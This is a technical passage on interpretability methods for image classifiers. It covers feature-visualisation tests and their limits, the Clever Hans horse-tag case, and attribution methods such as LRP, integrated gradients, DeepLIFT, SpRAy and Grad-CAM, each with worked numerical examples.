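Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. It uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references, $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, $q^+$ the correct photograph and $q^-$ the wrong one. With *s* as the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the program estimates the probability of a correct choice as

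$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and α sets how far that probability is from 0.5. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong photograph has 0.4 and 0.5. The bracket is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, which is positive, so the program gives the correct photograph the higher probability. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such trials.

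The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on the same units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The program also worked on units that nobody had tested. It picked the easiest and hardest of these in GoogLeNet and a ResNet, and 236 new participants found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. GoogLeNet scored highest, so much of what researchers believe about feature visualisation may come from an unusually favourable network. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. Similarly, the score of a single ResNet peaked after the first pass through the training images, then declined as its accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network first learns simple detectors for colours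 and shapes, which people easily understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

The program succeeded by measuring how similar the images look, without any information about the unit. People may have done much the same, in which case a correct choice is weak evidence that they understood the unit.

### Flaws in the two-choice task

Two recent studies confirm that people can choose correctly for the wrong reasons. One of them, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; journal publication 2026), tested 481 people and identified a semantic confound, in which people can work out the answer from what the photographs depict. It also compared single units with directions extracted by CRAFT, using photographs as references. People found the directions easier, especially in deeper layers. The automated score had shown no such advantage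 for features from sparse autoencoders, so the choice between units and directions remains open here too.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a control in which the strongly activating references were replaced with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer's score was therefore further above its new baseline (about 26 points) than the ResNet's (about 23 points).

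This weakens comparisons between networks more than the comparison between photographs and synthesised images. Borowski and colleagues also ran trials without weakly activating references, so participants could not answer by elimination, and photographs were still more helpful than synthesised images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The study covered six vision transformers and no convolutional networks. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86 and DINOv2, a newer general-purpose network, scored 71. On the description task, though, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features. Each explanation combined a MACO image with photographs and heatmaps, so we can't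 tell from this study how much the synthesised image contributed.

The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is a reason for caution about newer synthesis methods. Zhou and colleagues, for example, asked raters, including two AI models, to describe what the images had in common and score how clear it was. The raters did not have to predict a unit's response, and a clear image can still lead to a wrong prediction.

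### Do synthesised images take the same path as photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised a check that needs no participants. If a synthesised image of a cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They used images synthesised for class scores, because what those units should detect is known.

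For each layer of Inception-V1 they compared pairs of images by rank correlation, which is 1 if two images put the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the result:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{synthesised}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

The term $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ is the correlation between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{synthesised}}$ is the correlation between a synthesised image and photographs of its class. If these were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the similarity would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. A value of 1 means that a synthesised image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza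 does.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that a synthesised image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour, but the similarity was also low in middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

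The check is useful for new synthesis methods, but its result allows a milder interpretation. Rank correlation counts every activation in a layer equally, including the many that have no bearing on cats. A synthesised image could excite the few relevant units as a photograph does and still have a low correlation, because it lacks a photograph's background and lighting. The check also concerned class scores, whereas Borowski and colleagues had tested units inside the network. The check does show that a synthesised image gets a high "cat" score largely through activity that photographs of cats do not produce.

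Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. A regulator therefore cannot rely on such images to audit a network that someone else trained.

### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no version of activation maximisation can be reliable for every network. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image and returns an activation. They assume a perfect visualisation, which gives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. They then ask how well anyone could predict *f* for other images.

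The difficulty arises even for functions of one number *x* between 0 and 1. Both $x^{20}$ and $x^{1/20}$ increase throughout, from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, so their visualisations would be identical. But at *x* = 0.5 the first is almost 0 and the second is about 0.97. The safest prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by nearly half the range in both cases, and one could make it without seeing the visualisation.

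The theorem extends this to neural networks. Take any rule *D* that turns a visualisation into predictions, and any unit *f*. There is always another possible unit *f*′ with exactly the same visualisation for which the largest error is at least half the range:

$$\sup_x \, \lvert f'(x) - D(x) \rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A second theorem rules out any guarantee of predicting even whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

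Images that maximise and minimise a unit's activation help predict its response to other images only under strong assumptions about the unit. If we know that a function of one variable is a straight line, its two ends determine everything in between. With two pixels, knowing that the function is linear is not enough. Suppose a unit computes *a*·*x*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*x*₂, with *a* between 0 and 1. Whatever *a* is, the unit is most active when both pixels are white and least active when both are black. When only the first pixel is white, the activation is *a*, which the visualisation does not reveal. This depends on the limits placed on the image. With a fixed norm, as Erhan and colleagues used, the image that most activates the unit would reveal *a*. A strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change from one image to the next also helps.

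This worst-case result shows that misleading units are possible, but not that training often produces them. Participants who saw synthesised images chose correctly 82% of the time, so GoogLeNet's units are evidently less misleading than the theorem allows. People did even better with a unit's strongest and weakest photographs, although these don't determine its other responses either. But the near-chance accuracy at the 99th percentile is the kind of failure to expect from a method that shows only extremes.

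Olah and colleagues, who introduced the 2017 method, warned in a passage quoted by Geirhos and colleagues that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They advised looking at dataset examples as well, as they had done for unit 143. That is sensible advice, although in the experiment with covered photographs people did no better with both kinds of image than with either kind alone. Dataset examples can also be manipulated.

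Geirhos and colleagues still consider synthesised images useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a unit does. The images were used for exploration in the dumbbell example, where they suggested a link with arms that was later tested with TCAV.

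## The horse classifier and the copyright tag: dividing a score among pixels

A heatmap can reveal a shortcut from a single photograph, whereas the synthesised images that revealed the arms on the dumbbells represented a whole class. The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. The benchmark's makers collected the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse photographs very often had such a watermark. The tags went unnoticed for years, until heatmaps of one classifier highlighted the corner instead of the horse.

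*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the case, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined it further. Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions.

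### Which classifier used the tag

Both studies compared a convolutional network with a Fisher-vector classifier. The network, a close relative of AlexNet, was trained on ImageNet and then adjusted to PASCAL VOC. The Fisher-vector classifier, an older type, describes small patches of an image with a fixed formula, summarises the descriptions statistically and applies a linear classifier to the summary. Only the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the copyright tag.

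Their test results did not reveal this. On horses, the Fisher-vector classifier had an average precision (a measure of how consistently it ranks horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45%, and the network had 81.60%. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output and heatmap hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier identified a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show how the tag affects the output. They involved only a few pictures, but results from the whole test set are consistent with them. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than without one, and the tag made little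 difference to the network's results.

One likely reason is that the Fisher-vector classifier computes separate summaries for eight areas of the image, so a mark that always appears in the same corner gets its own set of features. The network had also trained on far more varied animals in ImageNet, including zebras and chestnut horses, before it trained on any PASCAL VOC pictures.

Heatmaps for other convolutional networks have also highlighted the copyright tag. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, trained a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007. They sampled slightly different versions of the network by switching off units at random, and made a heatmap for each. The tag was still relevant in the most cautious summary, which keeps only pixels with positive relevance in 95% of the versions. They showed this for two horse pictures and did not report removing the tag, so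 their evidence is weaker than the evidence from the edited photographs. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a convolutional network to treat horses as anomalies among ImageNet photographs. Its heatmaps highlighted the tags in some pictures and the bars and fences around the horses in others.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps in the horse case came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP divides the score among the pixels, whereas a gradient map shows how the score would respond to small changes in them. Positive shares count as evidence for the class and negative shares as evidence against it.

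The method starts at the output, whose relevance is the score *f*(*x*), and works backwards. Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

The last sum runs over the pixels. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed on the forward pass, which is its activation *a* times the weight *w*:

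$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} \, R_j$$

A neuron with relevance 1 might have two inputs, with activations of 1 and 2 and weights of 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, which add up to 1, so their shares of the relevance are also 3 and −2. The second input has a negative share because it lowered the neuron's activation.

Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. One could divide the relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, which would give shares of 0.6 and 0.4. These also add up to 1, but the second input would appear to be evidence for something it counted against.

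### Why different layers use different rules

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which many rules can satisfy at least approximately. The table applies the common ones to the same neuron:

| Rule | Shares of the two inputs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 and −2 | a linear classifier at the output |
| ε-rule, with ε = 1 | 1.5 and −1 | fully connected layers |
| αβ-rule, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 and −1 | convolutional layers |
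| αβ-rule, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 and 0 | convolutional layers |
| *w*²-rule | 0.9 and 0.1 | the layer next to the pixels |
| Flat rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | the layer next to the pixels |

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.98 sum to 0.02, which gives shares of 150 and −149. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator to prevent this, but some relevance is lost, so its shares in the table add up to only 0.5.

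The αβ-rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_h z_{hj}^{+}} - \beta \, \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_h z_{hj}^{-}} \right) R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

The total stays the same as long as α − β = 1. This rule suits layers that follow a ReLU, because their inputs are never negative, so a positive weight always excites the next neuron and a negative one always inhibits it. α sets how much of each effect the heatmap shows.

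Pixels need different treatment because a black pixel usually has the value 0, so its contribution is also 0. The first four rules would then give it no relevance, even if the network depended on its being black. The *w*²-rule avoids this by using only the squared weights, and the flat rule avoids it by treating all inputs equally. Lapuschkin and colleagues used both in networks that played Atari games on a black screen. They also needed the flat rule for the Fisher-vector classifier, because its patch descriptions have no separate weight for each pixel. This makes its heatmaps look coarse.

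*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines two rules in one network, with the ε-rule in the fully connected layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. Such combinations are practical, but users must make choices that the network does not determine. A test is a better basis for these choices than how pleasing the heatmap looks. For the Fisher-vector classifier, *Analyzing Classifiers* uses an ε of 100, although it breaks conservation, because those heatmaps did best in a test that covered regions with noise in order of relevance and measured how fast the score fell.

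### Gradient times input and saturation

In networks with ReLUs, the basic rule gives the same result, up to a scaling factor, as gradient times input, a much simpler method that multiplies the slope for each pixel by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note this in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. In the example above, the slopes are the weights, 3 and −1, and multiplying them by the activations gives 3 and −2 again. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows why the methods agree. At each nonlinearity, LRP in effect replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, since both are 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't.

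The basic rule therefore shares the gradient's problem with saturation. Consider a network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input attributes 0 to *x*, even though *x* is the only input and the score would be 0 if *x* were 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), proposed measuring the slope along a whole path instead of at one point. The user chooses a baseline *x*′, such as a black image. The program moves from the baseline to the actual image in a straight line, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

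$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives 1, the whole score. In practice, a program estimates the average by sampling points on the path. Four evenly spaced points, at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, have slopes of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average 0.5.

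Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. Sensitivity requires that if an image and its baseline differ in only one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates sensitivity in the saturation example. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, and also completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

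LRP violates implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). For example, a network can compute the larger of two positive numbers *a* and *b* as *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) or as *a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, both networks output a score of 2. Under the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, *b* gets 1 directly in the first network and *a* gets 1 through the ReLU. In the second network the ReLU is inactive, so *a* gets the full 2.

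This looks like a defect if the explanation is supposed to describe the function from images to scores. But someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its score may want different explanations for the two networks, because they compute it differently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Sundararajan and colleagues with showing that integrated gradients are the only method to satisfy a set of axioms that includes sensitivity and implementation invariance. That result gives little reason to prefer integrated gradients to anyone who rejects one of the axioms.

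### Choosing a baseline

The axioms do not determine the baseline, and the result can depend heavily on it. In the saturation example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 reduces the attribution from 1 to 0, because *f*(1) and *f*(2) are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole score.

A black baseline image often meets that condition, but black pixels don't differ from it, so their attribution is always 0. A black horse would therefore be almost invisible in the heatmap, as would a white horse with a white baseline. Gradient times input has this problem too because, as Shrikumar and colleagues observe, it implicitly uses a baseline of zeros.

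They advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used black, the background of every image. For DNA sequences they used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. Bach and colleagues also considered an approximation that needs a reference point, and suggested using a nearby image on which the classifier is undecided.

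Photographs have no natural neutral version, so it is better to choose a baseline that specifies the comparison we want to make. If the baseline is the same horse photograph with the tag edited out, every pixel outside the tag gets an attribution of 0, and by completeness the attributions of the tag's pixels sum to exactly the drop in score when the tag is removed. With a black baseline, the heatmap would show a much less specific comparison, between the whole picture and a black image.

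### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also compares an image with a baseline, which they call a reference. It runs the network on both and records how much each neuron's activation differs. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the change in its output divided by the change in its input.

In the saturation example, the input of the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at *x* = 2, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is −1/−2, or 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula for *f* cancel out, and multiplying 0.5 by the change of 2 in *x* gives 1, the same result as integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time.

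DeepLIFT is faster than integrated gradients because it needs one backward pass instead of one for every point on the path. However, *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) cites evidence that DeepLIFT behaves erratically in networks that multiply activations together, where integrated gradients still gave reasonable results.

Both methods can give no credit to an input that matters. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two numbers, 3 and 2, and the baseline is 0 for both. The output is 2, and both methods give all the credit to the second number, even though setting either number to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Completeness doesn't rule this out, because credits of 0 and 2 add up correctly. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule for such cases, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and approximates Shapley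 values, a way of sharing credit fairly.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

All these methods explain one prediction at a time, and nobody can study a heatmap for every image in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group.

The program computes heatmaps for all images of a class and shrinks them, in the horse case to 20 × 20 values. It links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and records the links in a table *W*. From this it calculates another table, the graph Laplacian:

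$$L = D - W$$

Here *D* lists the number of links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of *L*, numbers that summarise its structure, indicate how many groups there are. Four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1 (rounded). The second is no longer zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such jumps, using a normalised version of the table so that classes of different sizes are comparable.

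For the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Neither the photographs nor the convolutional network's heatmaps fell into separate groups in this way, so the groups reflected how the Fisher-vector classifier worked.

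SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the convolutional network. To make photographs square for training, the researchers had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the edge. An aeroplane in a clear sky therefore got smooth blue strips above and below, and a small group of heatmaps for "aeroplane" highlighted those strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected the network's heatmaps by hand. To test whether the strips mattered, they made the pictures square in other ways, including mirroring, cropping and filling the space with plain colours or random noise. Every alternative lowered the aeroplane score, noise most of all, which showed that the network was using the strips as part of its evidence for aeroplanes, though not the main part.

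A person has to decide which of SpRAy's groups are shortcuts, for example by judging that a hurdle isn't part of a horse. SpRAy can miss a shortcut whose position varies from picture to picture, because it compares heatmaps by where they are bright. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, used SpRAy on a single picture of trousers instead of a dataset. They sampled many versions of a small network and sorted the resulting heatmaps into seven groups, which they interpreted as different strategies for recognising the same object.

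### Concept relevance propagation

A heatmap is harder to interpret when the shortcut lies on top of the object than when it sits in an empty corner. Some of ImageNet's training pictures for "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters, generally in the middle of the image. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used VGG-16 that relies on these watermarks to recognise cartons. An ordinary heatmap that is bright in the middle of such a picture doesn't show whether the network used the cardboard or the characters.

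*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat et al., 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation, which separates the two by combining heatmaps with feature visualisation. The method runs LRP back to a chosen layer, keeps one unit's relevance, sets the others' to zero, and continues to the pixels. Repeating this for a layer's three units, with relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, gives three heatmaps with those totals, which add up to the ordinary heatmap. To show what each unit stands for, the method collects the dataset examples in which the unit was most relevant to the output, rather than those that activate it most, since a unit can be very active without affecting the score.

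Achtibat and colleagues used the method on another VGG-16 and found units that responded to a watermark in pictures of the class "safe". They switched off the 20 most relevant of these units one after another and concluded from the results that the network also had legitimate features for recognising safes, so it could still work on pictures without a watermark. They warned against deleting such units altogether, because they may be legitimately useful for other classes, and suggested correcting only the affected class.

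The method explains a prediction in terms of single units, so a polysemantic unit would make the explanation ambiguous again. *Disentangled Explanations* instead looks for relevant directions in activation space. Using directions does not remove the side effect Achtibat and colleagues warned about, as Flovik's 2025 edits showed with towers and petrol pumps.

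## Grad-CAM: a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM attributes a class score to locations in the last convolutional layer, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients attribute it to individual pixels. Units in that layer respond to objects and their parts, and each feature map still shows roughly where in the image a pattern occurs. The fully connected layers after it lose this spatial information. For VGG-16, the heatmap has only 196 cells.

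### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM grew out of a simpler method that works only on certain networks. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network reduces each feature map of the last convolutional layer to its average, and a single fully connected layer computes the class scores from these averages. GoogLeNet and ResNet both end this way. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), *Z* the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map *k* to class *c*. Apart from a constant, the class score is

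$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Both expressions add up the same products in a different order. The first sums over the positions in each map, then over the maps. The second sums over the maps at each position first, so its inner sum is that position's contribution to the score. The grid of these contributions is the class activation map (CAM), and its average equals the score. For a photograph of a domed building, the CAM for "dome" highlighted the round top and the CAM for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

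AlexNet and the VGG networks end in several fully connected layers, so this rearrangement doesn't work for them. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer and average pooling, then retrained. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. But the maps located objects well. In ImageNet's localisation test, boxes drawn around the brightest region had a top-5 error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate choice of boxes. The gradient maps of 2013 had an error of 46.4%.

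### From weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to change the network. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, carries the gradient of a class score $y^c$ back to the last convolutional layer and averages the slopes over each feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

These averages take the place of the weights in a class activation map, and a ReLU removes the negative values:

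$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

In a network with global average pooling, the slope is the same at every position of a map and proportional to $w^c_k$, so Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM. In other networks the slopes differ between positions, so their average only summarises them.

Take a layer with two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions, where the average slopes are 0.5 and −0.25:

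```
map 1     map 2     0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2     after ReLU

1  0      0  0      0.5    0                       0.5  0
0  0      0  2      0     -0.5                     0    0
```

The ReLU keeps only the top left and removes the bottom right, because the pattern there counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that such regions probably belong to other classes. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error in a localisation test from 59.65% to 74.98%.

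The gradient can start from any output, including an answer to a question about a picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

In VGG-16 the grid measures 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Grad-CAM enlarges the grid by interpolation, which produces smooth blobs and hides how little detail there is. Thin objects such as bicycles can disappear. Earlier layers can have finer grids, but their units respond to more local patterns, and heatmaps made from those layers were worse at locating a cat.

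Programs usually rescale the map so that its brightest point is 1, which removes information about how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a class can have a clear heatmap even when the network gives it a probability of almost zero.

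Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, with the output of guided backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the result shows stripes, ears and eyes. But the detail from guided backpropagation is much the same for every class, so the visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used them.

### The tests of 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested localisation with an unmodified VGG-16. For the network's first guess, the localisation error was 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 61.12% with gradient maps, compared with 57.20% for CAM on the retrained network. Grad-CAM thus located objects about as well as CAM, without CAM's loss of classification accuracy.

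For the second test, they chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained objects of exactly two categories, and made heatmaps for one category at a time. They showed 43 online workers heatmaps for 90 image-category pairs and asked which of the two categories each one depicted. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. That is a clear improvement, but guessing would have given 50% if the workers simply chose between two names.

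The third test concerned trust. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on these photographs, with an average precision of 79.09% against 69.20%. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers a heatmap from each network, using only images that both had classified correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Most of the preference for VGG-16 therefore appeared without Grad-CAM. The workers may also have preferred the tidier picture, which here came from the more accurate network.

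Only the last test concerned faithfulness. It compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering patches of an image in turn and measuring how far the class score falls. Occlusion maps serve as a reference because they record actual changes in the output. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with these maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, but its correlation is weak, with one ranking accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.254² ≈ 0.065). Occlusion maps are also an imperfect reference, since they change with the size of the patch.

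### Doctors and nurses

The best-known use of Grad-CAM in the 2016 work was to find a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each term. It did well on held-out images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had classified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

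They then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, the new heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

Here the heatmap led to a correction that worked, which most demonstrations don't offer. But the retraining tested whether the imbalance mattered, not whether the heatmaps were accurate. A highlighted face could equally have pointed to age or expression, and only the pattern of errors and the count of men and women identified gender. Anyone who had counted the people in the search results could have made the same correction without a heatmap.

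### Averaging away the position

The main technical objection to Grad-CAM is that averaging the slopes can make it highlight places that have no effect on the score. In the example above, suppose the slopes for map 1 are 2 at the bottom right and 0 everywhere else. Their average is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM still highlights the top left, even though the slope there is 0 and so the map's value of 1 has no effect on the score. The score does depend on map 1 at the bottom right, but map 1 is 0 there and so adds nothing to the heatmap at that position.

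The remedy proposed by Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, is to skip the average and multiply each value by its own slope:

$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. At the top left, this gives 0 × 1 = 0, so the false highlight disappears. HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If only one fully connected layer follows, the slopes are that layer's weights, and the products add up to the class score apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin used this to prove that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raised the score.

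The proof covers fewer networks than the title suggests. With global average pooling, as in an ordinary ResNet, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical at the last convolutional layer, so the objection does not apply. Neither method has a guarantee for VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. In their experiments on photographs, Draelos and Carin used modified networks with one fully connected layer and no average pooling.

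On 250 pairs of heatmaps from those networks, online workers mostly judged the Grad-CAM version to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object than the HiResCAM one. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, although it was the less faithful method. Draelos and Carin therefore reject such overlap as a test of an explanation. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tracks, so it will overlap poorly with the outline of the train. The same argument weakens the localisation results of 2016 as evidence for Grad-CAM. An unfaithful heatmap matters more in medicine. For two lung abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

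In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network like VGG-16 whose output cannot depend on the bottom 24% of the image, so part of the right explanation is known. They did this by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the lower rows of the last feature maps to the next layer. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, against 90.4% without the restriction. They tested it on 100 composite images with one animal in the part that could affect the output and another of the same class in the part that could not.

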